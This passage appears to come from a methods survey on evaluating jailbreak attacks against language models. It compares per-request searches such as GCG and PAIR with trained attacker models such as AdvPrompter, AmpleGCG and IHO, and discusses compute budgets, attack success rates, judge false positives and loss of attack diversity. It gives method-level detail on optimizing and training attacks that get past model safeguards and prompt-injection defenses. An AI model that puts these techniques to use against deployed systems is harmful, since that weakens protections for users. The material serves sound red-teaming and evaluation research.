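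This is a per-request search if the weights reset between samples, but if they carry over, the attacker is already partly amortized. Nasr and colleagues don't state whether they reset the weights. Their appendix describes separate sessions for each sample, a scoring function for each defense, and weight updates across sessions. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Against one defense, Data Sentinel, they optimized average accuracy over a whole task, so at least that training was per task. The safest reading is that they adapted the attacker to each defense, but the paper doesn't show how much it shared across requests. The attacker's successes are valid lower bounds on exploitability whether or not the weights were reset, but they aren't a reliable reference for per-request search.

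This kind of search stalls when every attempt gets the same low score, because training then has no better attempts to reinforce. Against Data Sentinel, the scores stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes by chance, and then rose quickly. The search can also raise the score in ways that reveal little about the defense. Against a defense called StruQ, the attacker did this by repeating a string many times.

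Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses using reinforcement learning, GCG, human attackers and a search in which a language model rewrites the best earlier candidates. They reached success rates above 90% against most of the defenses. Against RPO, a defensive prompt that its developers had optimized against attacks, reinforcement learning reached 98% and GCG reached 96%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rewriting search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The success rate was lower, at 71%, against a filter called PIGuard.

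An attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. MELON detects injections by running the target a second time with a different instruction. The rewriting search beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. The researchers picked whichever attack looked most promising for each defense, so these figures don't rank the methods.

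### An affirmative opening is not a harmful answer

GCG optimizes for the probability of an opening phrase because one pass through the target model computes it, whereas measuring harm takes a full response and a judge. Zou and colleagues also wanted to avoid specifying an entire answer, since many different answers would be harmful. They expected that once a model began to agree, it would continue.

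A target model can produce the opening phrase an attack optimizes for and then refuse or go off topic, and it can comply fully without ever using the phrase. Errors in the phrase also carry over to the attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that an entry in the benchmark HarmBench asks about one kind of scam but has an opening about another, and that the optimized attack produced the wrong scam.

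Beyer and colleagues also tracked how harmful the target's responses became during GCG runs. The responses fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. As the search went on, refusals became rarer, but on most models the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals barely changed. The opening phrase, which rewards only agreement, does not seem to explain this, because a variant of GCG that rewards harmfulness directly showed much the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues could not explain why.

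Another experiment dropped the fixed phrase and searched for suffixes that make the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible. After 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B, this objective succeeded 29% of the time with one response per request, compared with 37% for the standard objective. With 50 responses per request, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the standard objective. An objective that performs poorly with one response can therefore still be good for measuring ASR@50.

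### Dividing the budget between optimizing and sampling

A search can use computation to improve the attack or to sample more responses to the attacks it already has. GCG normally optimizes the attack for hundreds of steps and then samples a single response, which accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation.

Beyer and colleagues tested other ways of dividing compute between optimizing the prompt and sampling responses, using five attacks on four open models and 100 requests. They saved the prompt from every optimization step, sampled many responses to each, and then calculated what different divisions would have achieved. One optimization step took between 35 and 392 times as much compute as one extra response, depending on the attack. For GCG, 200 responses took about as much compute as two steps.

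Matching the harm that the standard method achieves took the least computation with 100 to 200 responses and far fewer steps, which in some cases cut the computation by a factor of 100. At equal computation, sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. How the samples were spread over the run made little difference. These gains remained after correcting for the judge's false positives.

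The extra responses also changed which model looked safer. Under GCG with one response, Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 32%. With 50 responses, Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. For the other attacks, much of the apparent benefit of a long search may come from having more chances to succeed.

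A reference search that takes only one response per request is therefore likely to be weak for the compute it uses. Sampling more responses is an easy way to improve it, as long as the evaluator counts each response as an attempt and gives the trained attacker the same number of attempts.

### Signs that a search has not converged

If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the search has not converged. Beetham and colleagues' attack, averaged over six targets, succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100, so there is no sign that 79% is the limit.

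A flat curve is harder to interpret. In Hughes and colleagues' data, success on Claude 3 Opus seemed to level off at large budgets. The search had stopped whenever the automatic judge reported a success. Human reviewers later rejected some of these successes, and those requests counted as failures even though the search had not used its full budget. Nasr and colleagues' rewriting search leveled off because it usually stopped finding improvements after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries. It ended with a success rate of 69% on 29 test scenarios, while human attackers, taken together, broke all 29.

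Repeating the search from a different starting point helps to tell whether a flat curve means the search has converged. Suppose two runs each break six of the ten soups, with four in common. Together they have broken eight, so neither run had converged. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many soups are breakable. The second run broke four of the first run's six, or two thirds. If it also broke two thirds of all the breakable soups, there are nine of them. This is probably an underestimate, because both runs tend to break the same easy soups. Nasr and colleagues ran their search only once per scenario and saw high variance between runs, so they expect that restarts would have helped considerably.

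Restarts can't reveal a weakness that every run shares. If both runs break the same six soups, the other four may be safe, or the method may be unable to find what works on them. Only a different method can distinguish these possibilities, as the shared suffix did for GCG on Llama-2. The comparison with human attackers is less even, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search had one run. The best single person among those who tried all 29 scenarios broke 75% of them, not far above the search's 69%.

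The second method also has to stay within the same attack space. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests and got nearly all of them to work. This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 was more exploitable than the suffix results suggested. But it doesn't show that the search missed a suffix that would have worked, because rewording the request was outside the search's attack space.

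## Training one attacker for many requests

An amortized attacker can learn what works from a search that runs during training, from the saved results of earlier searches, from ordinary text, or from a judge's scores.

### AdvPrompter: search, then imitate

Paulus and colleagues' attacker, AdvPrompter, is an ordinary language model that reads a request x and writes a suffix q of up to 30 tokens. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the total loss over the training requests:

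min over θ of Σₓ L(x, q_θ(x)).

L is low when a suffix makes a set phrase of agreement likely and reads like ordinary text. It weights the t-th token of the phrase by 1/t because the first few tokens largely determine whether the target complies.

Neural networks usually learn by following the gradient of the loss, but a suffix consists of discrete tokens, so there is no smooth path from the weights to the loss. Reinforcement learning gets around this, but the standard algorithm that Paulus and colleagues tried did not produce an effective attacker. They alternate between two steps instead:

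1. For each request in a small batch, a search looks for a suffix with a lower loss than the attacker's own, but one that the attacker is still fairly likely to write.
2. The suffixes go into a store of 256, which favors those that broke the target and have a low loss. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write suffixes from the store.

The search builds each suffix token by token. It keeps four partial suffixes, and the attacker proposes 48 next tokens for each. The search computes the loss for every proposal and randomly picks four to continue, favoring those with low loss. The search requires the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

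Because the attacker proposes the candidates, the search improves as the attacker learns. Early in training, the search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a per-request search that also writes readable text. Later it matches or beats AutoDAN while testing far fewer candidates. Training on 312 requests takes about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter target.

How the attacker is initialized can greatly affect its success rate. In one variant, the attacker first learned to imitate suffixes that the search had found against another model, Vicuna-13B, and then trained against the actual target. This extra step made little difference on Vicuna-7B, but on Llama 2 it raised ASR@10 on held-out requests from 8% to 46%. Both versions used the same network and loss, so most of the shortfall on Llama 2 without this step came from imperfect training and not from sharing one attacker across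 requests.

### AmpleGCG: learning from saved searches

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) finish all the searching before training the attacker. Their training data comes from GCG, which tests hundreds of suffixes at every step but returns only the one with the lowest loss.

GCG discards many suffixes that work. When Liao and Sun tried every suffix that GCG had tested on 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of requests broken rose from 20% to 77%. Broken requests averaged about 12,000 working suffixes each. The suffix with the lowest loss can fail because the loss covers the whole opening phrase. If the later words are very likely but the first is not, the loss is low, yet the target may start with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. AdvPrompter's 1/t weights address the same problem.

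Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests and used two automatic judges to remove the suffixes that failed. They kept up to 200 working suffixes per request. Suffixes from the same GCG step differ by only a token or so, so they divided the suffixes into 100 bands by loss and drew from each band in turn to get more variety. They then trained a language model on about 58,000 pairs of a request x and a working suffix a, minimizing

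−Σ log π_θ(a | x).

This training does not use the target. In Amos's terms, it is regression-based amortization, in which a model learns to reproduce known solutions. Objective-based amortization instead trains the model on the loss itself. AdvPrompter's objective is of this kind, but it is optimized through repeated regressions, each on slightly better suffixes than the last.

An attacker trained on saved searches can do better than those searches. GCG found no working suffix against Llama-2 for 127 of the 445 requests, and Liao and Sun left these out of the training data. They later tested the trained attacker on 56 of the excluded requests, and it broke nearly all of them. Suffixes that work on some requests evidently also work on others where the search had failed.

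This training also encourages variety. The loss becomes very large if the attacker gives any of the 200 suffixes almost no probability, so the attacker has to spread its probability over all of them. It then generates many suffixes in parallel, with a penalty when one suffix uses the same tokens as the others. It can generate 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds.

### Inpainting: working backwards from the answer

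*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion language model to write attack prompts, without training an attacker. Most language models write from left to right, so they can easily continue a prompt with a response. An attacker has the reverse problem of finding a prompt that leads to a chosen response. A diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so it can fill in a missing prompt as well as a missing response.

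For leek soup, the evaluator would write the beginning of a recipe as the desired response y*. The attack, called inpainting, then works as follows:

1. It starts with a prompt and a response made up entirely of masked tokens.
2. The model predicts all the tokens, and the program overwrites the predicted response with y*.
3. The program keeps some of the predicted prompt tokens, masks the others again and returns to the second step.
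4. After 64 rounds, it outputs the finished prompt.

The result is approximately a random draw from p(prompt | y*), the distribution of prompts that tend to come before such a response in the model's training text. The attack generates the whole prompt, so it has a larger attack space than a suffix generator. It succeeded less often when Lüdke and colleagues fixed the beginning of the prompt.

The number of draws needed depends on α, the chance that a single draw works on a given request. If α is 0.5%, at least one of 100 independent draws succeeds 39% of the time. With 2,000 draws, the number used in the main experiments, at least one almost always succeeds.

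Lüdke and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably large if both the diffusion model and the target roughly reproduce the patterns of ordinary text. They have fairly good evidence for the condition on the diffusion model. On the most robust targets, diffusion models trained on more text made better attackers. Versions tuned to answer questions did poorly, apparently because they had lost the ability to work backwards.

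By design, safety training moves the target away from ordinary text and lowers α. The attacker cannot adjust because it never interacts with the target. For example, training a target on prompts from a diffusion model substantially reduces inpainting's success. This training also helps against a variety of other attacks, but testing the target only with inpainting would probably overestimate its safety.

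### IHO: learning from a judge

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) start with an inpainting attacker and train it against the target. They call the method Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). While preparing it, they found a bug in the original inpainting code, which Lüdke and colleagues have since fixed. Inpainting results from before and after the fix may therefore not be comparable.

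IHO's objective is the average harmfulness of the target's responses over n training requests:

max over θ of (1/n) Σₓ E[h(x, y)].

Here the attacker writes an attack for request x, the target responds with y, and the judge gives y a score h between 0 and 1. If every score were either 0 or 1, the objective would be the average of r(x), the single-attempt success rate defined earlier. Limbach and colleagues use a graded score so that the attacker can learn from partial successes.

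Training needs only the text of the target's responses. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a large number of 32-token attacks, the target responds to them, and the judge scores the responses.
2. For each request separately, the program ranks the attacks by score. It takes the top 3% as "chosen", provided they score at least 0.35, and the bottom 3% as "rejected". It pairs the best attack with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.
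3. Training makes the attacker favor the chosen attack in each pair, and it stops when the average score of newly sampled attacks no longer rises.
4. The updated attacker writes new attacks for the next cycle.

Both attacks in a pair have to target the same request because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the worst attack on an easy request scores 0.5 and the best attack on a hard one scores 0.4. Pairing them would teach the attacker to avoid its best attack on the hard request. A request on which no attack reaches 0.35 provides no pairs. The attacker can improve on that request only through what it learns from other requests, which may be enough to produce pairs in a later cycle.

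For a chosen attack a⁺ and a rejected attack a⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π_θ(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π_θ(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π₀ is the attacker before any training. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the attacker becomes twice as likely to write a⁺ and half as likely to write a⁻, the bracket equals log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Separating a pair further helps less and less. A larger β makes these returns diminish sooner, which keeps the attacker closer to where it started.

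The same code can train an attacker on one request or on many. Limbach and colleagues used the one-request version to tune the method. For the main experiments, they saved computation by training one attacker per target on 60 requests. They held out another 40 requests.

| | One request | 60 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sampled per cycle | 512 | 15,360 |
| Attacks per request per cycle | 512 | 256 on average |
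| Most pairs per request per cycle | 16 | about 8 |
| Cycles | 6 | 6 |

IHO is useful for measuring the amortization gap because its two versions differ mainly in how much they share across requests, whereas AdvPrompter and GCG differ in attack space, objective and algorithm. The evaluator would still have to give both versions of IHO the same number of samples per request. The one-request version learns nothing if none of its samples reaches 0.35, so it can do worse than the shared attacker on hard requests.

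The training objective can also differ from the evaluator's measure of success. Limbach and colleagues applied IHO to a PAIR-type attacker and tested it on a target defended with Circuit Breakers. The average judge score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but the success rate, which counted only scores of at least 0.8, fell. They suspect that the attacker learned to ask for milder things, which got slightly harmful answers more often.

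### Why rewarding success makes attacks less varied

An attacker gets its highest single-attempt success rate by using only its best attack for each request, as the proof of the per-request ceiling showed.

A small advantage can grow quickly during training. Suppose one way of framing a request succeeds 50% of the time and another 40%, and the attacker starts by using each half the time. If every round of training scales each framing's share in proportion to its success rate, the first framing has a share of 90% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. The second framing still succeeds 40% of the time, but the attacker hardly ever tries it.

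*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) reports such a collapse in attackers trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each request, GRPO samples a group of attacks and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group average. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, but a success gets no extra score for being different from the others.

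During training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two remedies meant to keep its choice of tokens random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the tokens random but did not change the dominant strategy. An attacker can word the same idea in many ways, so random wording does not guarantee a variety of ideas. The researchers suggest rewarding attacks whose strategy differs from earlier ones, but they did not test this.

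### Tracing the loss of variety

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how attack diversity changes when an attacker is trained with GRPO and rewarded only for success. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests, and another model converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning. Diversity retention is the average distance between the vectors for the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training.

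In three runs that trained the attacker and the target together, retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while ASR@1 rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, retention rose well above 1 before falling.

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing a co-trained run with one in which the target was frozen and one in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

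| Diversity retention | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Co-trained target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |

The middle column is the most relevant to an evaluator, whose target is also frozen, and the attacks in that column lost variety soonest. By iteration 24 the co-trained run had lost nearly as much, which suggests that updating the target delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

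Each column is a single run, and chance differences between runs were large early on. The first two runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. But the difference at iteration 12 is probably not all chance, because the frozen run was then three standard deviations below the average of four co-trained runs.

Tava considered six possible causes:

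| Possible cause | Evidence | Tava's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts, so fewer kinds of attack still work | Variety fell sooner with a frozen target | Not required |
| Some attacks work better than others from the start | Attacks most similar to an earlier success did 10 to 15 points better | Present in every run, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in 72 of 72 earlier updates | Consistent with the data, not directly tested |
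| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may distort the mix | The selected attacks resembled the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Variety also fell in the run with only small updates | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure reacts to longer attacks | Correcting for length raised final retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

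Tava proposes that the second and third causes act together: some attacks start with an advantage, and the reward amplifies it. This is consistent with how the objective is calculated, but Tava did not test whether the attacks would stay varied under a different reward. A single judge also decided which attacks succeeded, so the initial advantage could partly reflect that judge's bias.

### Recognizing a narrow attacker

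One symptom is that many attacks begin the same way. In the frozen run, the most common four-word opening accounted for 26% of training attacks at the first iteration, 66% at iteration 12 and 80% to 92% near the end. Attacks on different requests shared the same opening.

Late in that run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 60% of the time, and those with other openings 47%. The attacker had almost stopped writing attacks with other openings, even though they worked nearly as well. An evaluator who looked only at the attacker's output would miss the weaknesses those attacks exploit, and a developer who fixed only the common pattern would probably leave many of them in place.

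Simple text comparisons may not detect the problem. Tava also measured how many three-word phrases the attacks on the same request shared. This overlap hardly changed in any run, because even attacks with the same opening used different words later.

A narrow attacker's ASR@k curve may also flatten early. In the three-style example, the attacker that always used the first style gained much less from extra attempts than the one that picked styles at random.

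Tava's experiments could not show this effect because the target, the small model Phi-4-mini, was so easy to break that ASR@8 was 100% in every run by iteration 24. With a harder target, checking the openings can help tell whether a flat curve means the attacker has broken everything breakable or keeps repeating itself.

Training settings also affect variety. In Limbach and colleagues' tuning runs, token variety fell sharply at the highest learning rate, while their main measure of success was fairly stable over much of the range they tested. An evaluator who chooses settings by success alone could therefore get a needlessly narrow attacker.

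An attacker's success rate can also rise before its attacks become less varied. At iteration 8, Tava's co-trained attacker already had an ASR@8 of 92%, and its attacks were still slightly more varied than the untrained attacker's. An evaluator can save copies of the attacker at several stages of training and divide the attempts among them, which takes little extra work because the copies already exist.

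## Putting both on equal cost and the same judge

The ranking of two attackers can change with the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attacks and counted every response they drew from the target. With five responses per request from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-N succeeded on 43.5% of requests. TAP, in which an attacker model explores a tree of rewritten prompts, succeeded on 60.5%. With 100 responses, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

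Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Paulus and colleagues scored the same attacks on Mistral-7B with two judges. One checks for stock refusal phrases. The other, StrongREJECT, uses GPT-4 to grade the answer's content from 0 to 1, so its column shows average grades rather than shares of requests.

| Attack on Mistral-7B, one attempt | Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker (AdvPrompter) | 54.3% | 35.1% |
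| AutoDAN, universal suffix | 51.9% | 23.4% |
| GCG, universal suffix | 46.2% | 41.4% |

The trained attacker ranks first under one judge and GCG under the other. Paulus and colleagues write that the ranking stays the same, which is true of their results for ten attempts but not of these results.

The target's settings also have to be the same for both attackers. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and token filter. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. They also found that widely used attack software allows token sequences that no user could type, so both attackers' outputs should reach the target as ordinary text.

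### What to count

An evaluator pays for training the attacker (if there is one to train), generating attacks, querying the target and judging the responses.

He and colleagues use calls to the target model as the main budget and count calls to the attacker model separately. Every attack has to query the target, and anyone can count those queries, even when the target is a closed model whose computation is unknown. Providers also limit access and suspend accounts. Limbach and colleagues lost their OpenAI account during preliminary experiments with IHO, even though they had a research grant for red teaming.

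But an attack that needs few target calls may need a lot of other computation. ReNeLLM made the fewest target calls in He and colleagues' comparison, averaging 2.5 per request on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its attacker model rewrote a prompt repeatedly before sending it. For developers who test their own model and don't risk losing an account, those rewrites may matter more than the target calls. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, therefore records model passes, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and splits each into optimization and sampling.

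Queries made during training are easy to leave out. In Limbach and colleagues' main comparison, nearly every attack has a budget of 512 target responses per request. But IHO had already used 1,536 attacks per training request over its six training cycles, so on those requests it had about four times the stated budget. On held-out requests, 512 is the right count for each additional request, but it leaves out the queries used to train the attacker.

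The same comparison undercounts GCG. GCG ran for 500 steps and sampled 50 responses at each step, but Limbach and colleagues scored only the last 512 responses. Their efficiency ranking, in which GCG and IHO tie for first place, also leaves out GCG's optimization and IHO's training.

### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training the attacker, a the cost of running it on one request, and s the cost of one search. For R requests, the trained attacker costs T + Ra and the searches cost Rs. The trained attacker is cheaper when

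R > T / (s − a).

The times Paulus and colleagues reported in 2024 give a rough example. Training AdvPrompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took 972 minutes on two A100 GPUs. An individual search took 20.6 minutes with GCG and 22.9 minutes with AutoDAN. The trained attacker's running time is small enough to ignore.

| Assumption | Break-even against GCG | Break-even against AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
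| Searches also used two GPUs | 47 requests | 42 requests |
| Searches used one GPU | 94 requests | 85 requests |
| Two GPUs, ten full searches per request | 5 requests | 4 requests |

Paulus and colleagues don't say what hardware the searches ran on, so either of the first two rows could be right. The search times are also averages over all the target models, some of which had 12 or 13 billion parameters. Training against a 13-billion-parameter target took about 20 hours.

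The last row applies if the evaluator wants ten attempts per request and reruns the whole search for each attempt. Paulus and colleagues describe ASR@10 as requiring these reruns for the older methods. This assumption probably favors the trained attacker too much, because the evaluator can keep several suffixes from one GCG run or sample several responses to one suffix.

The break-even point also depends on how often the target changes. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model on 20 requests each and retrains the attacker every time. Training takes 81 hours in total, while the 100 GCG searches take 34. With 100 requests per version, training still takes 81 hours but the searches take 172. If the attacker worked on later versions without retraining, the break-even point would be lower, but the evaluator would have to check that the attacker was not weaker against them.

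These figures compare only cost, not what each method finds. They also come from an attacker trained on 312 requests, and one trained on 50 might do worse.

### Success as a function of compute

A single success rate doesn't show how much computation each success took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent per request. The paper estimates a model's forward pass at 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, and counts a backward pass as twice that. It adds up the operations of the target, the attacker model and the judge.

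The tests covered ten models and used GCG, PAIR and a template attack, which wraps the request in one of eight stock disguises chosen at random. Against the base version of Tulu 3, which has had no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten attempts. But to succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations per request, 6.4 times the 9.2 trillion that the template attack needed.

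The easier of two models to break can change with the attacker's compute budget. Under PAIR, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break than the original at low compute and harder at high compute. An evaluator who tested at only one budget could have concluded that the extra training helped or that it hurt, depending on the budget.

Ehghaghi and colleagues stop after ten attempts, but GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so their curves do not show what it would achieve with its usual budget. They also did not test a trained attacker. Its curve would start at T/R instead of zero, because the training cost is divided among the requests. The same attacker therefore has a different curve for each number of requests.

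Adding the judge's computation to the attack's can also distort the comparison. The smallest target had half a billion parameters, and its responses averaged at most about 320 tokens, so ten responses take at most about 3.2 trillion operations by the formula. Breaking half the requests with templates reportedly took 8.2 trillion operations, so at least 5 trillion must have come from the judge, which had 8 billion parameters. Because the judge stays the same size when the target grows, the reported 2.8-fold rise in total computation from the smallest target to one with 7 billion parameters understates how much the attack's own computation grew.

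### Success at any number of attempts

Suppose the evaluator has stored 512 attempts per request from the trained attacker but can afford only 100 from the search. Comparing them at 100 doesn't require running the trained attacker again. If k of m stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of n of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. With m = 512, k = 2 and n = 100, the formula gives 0.35. Averaging over all requests gives the expected ASR@100.

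Limbach and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ, which uses k/m as the success rate per attempt, gives an estimate that is too low on average. The function is concave, so underestimating the rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.32.

The formula works for attackers whose attempts are independent, such as best-of-N or a trained attacker that samples suffixes. PAIR's third attempt in a conversation depends on the first two, so single attempts drawn at random would not correspond to an actual search. The evaluator can draw whole conversations at random instead. If none of the 512 stored attempts succeeded, the formula gives zero for every n, although the 513th might have worked. The evaluator also has to keep collecting attempts after the first success, which He and colleagues' protocol does not do.

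### False positives add up

A judge that seems accurate on single responses can be useless over hundreds of attempts. Suppose the target never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses as harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Attempts per request | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
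| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 512 | 92% |

A trained attacker with 512 attempts would appear to beat a search with ten by 87 percentage points, on a target that neither ever broke. To keep the last row below 5%, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require people to label about 30,000 harmless responses and find no errors by the judge.

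In practice the judge's errors are not independent. If it wrongly flags 5% of the responses to one request in ten and none of the responses to the others, the average rate is still 0.5%, but these errors can make at most a tenth of the requests look broken. Giving both attackers the same number of attempts helps, but it makes the comparison fair only if the judge errs equally often on both attackers' responses.

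*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score that counted as harmful did not fix this. Combining judges did not fix it either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

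The coin-flip result is limited to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people labeled only those. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the flagged responses determine an attack's success rate. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

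The cutoff score for counting an attack as a success can also change the result a great deal. Against a model defended with Circuit Breakers, best-of-N succeeded on 55% of Limbach and colleagues' training requests at a StrongREJECT cutoff of 0.5, but on only 5% at their usual cutoff of 0.8.

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, the judge's input included the rewritten prompt but not the original request. One PAIR run began with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the prompt had become a question about how to share open-source software. The target answered it, and the judge scored the attack as a success.

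### How an attacker learns the judge's errors

Training an attacker on a judge's scores can teach it to exploit the judge's occasional errors. Suppose one style of attack gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, and the judge correctly flags each one. Another style never gets a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the responses. The second style earns twice the reward, so training makes it more common, and the measured success rate rises while the true rate falls.

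A search guided by a judge's scores has the same weakness, but its mistake affects only one request. A trained attacker may repeat the mistake on every request it is given.

One test is to score the trained attacker with a judge that was not used in training. IHO trains on StrongREJECT's scores, so Limbach and colleagues compared it with the untrained inpainting attacker on the 40 held-out requests, using both StrongREJECT and a separate judge from the HarmBench benchmark.

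| Defended target | Gain from training, StrongREJECT | Gain from training, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 47 points | 10 points |
| Latent adversarial training | 22 points | 20 points |
| Continuous adversarial training | 30 points | 25 points |

The second judge confirms most of the improvement on two of the targets, but only about a fifth of it on Circuit Breakers. The attacker may have learned to raise its StrongREJECT score there without getting more harmful answers, or the HarmBench judge may have rated the untrained attacker too highly. Circuit Breakers makes a model answer harmful requests with incoherent text, and Limbach and colleagues found that some judges score such text as harmful. A second judge won't reveal errors it shares with the first, so some human checking is hard to avoid.

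### Checking and correcting the success rate

For the human check, Limbach and colleagues sampled responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, and one of the researchers labeled up to 100 per attack and target without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The largest error was for the inpainting attack on Circuit Breakers. Its success rate was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT but 11.7% after the annotator checked all 65 flagged responses, so the judge's figure was 213% too high. IHO's rate on the same target also fell after correction but stayed clearly above inpainting's.

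Where people label only a sample, Limbach and colleagues estimate the judge's precision p, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. If the judge flagged K responses to a request, they count that request as

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

of a success, and then average over all requests. Suppose the precision is 30% and the judge flagged no responses for leek soup, one for tomato and five for onion. The three soups count as 0, 0.30 and 0.83, so the corrected success rate is 38%, compared with 67% before. This is also why Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request: five are much better evidence of a break than one.

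The formula assumes that each flagged response independently has the same chance of being real. If all five onion responses are the same recipe for a different soup, the right count is 0, but the formula gives 0.83. It also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed. And because p is an estimate, the corrected rate is slightly too low on average, for the same reason as the shortcut above. Limbach and colleagues therefore don't treat the corrected rate as a guaranteed lower bound on the true success rate.

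Another correction uses labels for unflagged responses too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen, which can be written as

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f),

where f is the false-positive rate and r is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. If the judge flags 2% of responses, f is 0.5% and r is 90%, the true rate is about 1.7%. This corrects the rate per response. It can't by itself correct ASR@k, which also depends on how the harmful responses are spread over the requests.

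The correction matters most when harmful responses are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if one item in 1,000 is a true violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false. Rogan and Gladen's formula also becomes unreliable when the judge performs near chance, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With r at 55% and f at 50%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points.

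Error rates measured on one target carry over to another only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, and Schwinn and colleagues' results make that doubtful. The same condition applies when comparing two attackers. Suppose a search and a trained attacker are each run on the same ten requests, and the judge flags one response per request for each of them. If the judge's precision is 80% for the search and 40% for the trained attacker, the expected number of real successes is eight and four, respectively. An evaluator who pooled the labels would estimate a precision of 60% and report six for each.

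## Measuring the gap

Several teams have compared amortized attackers with per-request searches on the same target models, and their results differ even on which does better. The per-request searches did 47 percentage points better than the amortized attacker in one comparison and 92 points worse in another. Much of this difference comes from how good the searches were.

### AdvPrompter against separate searches

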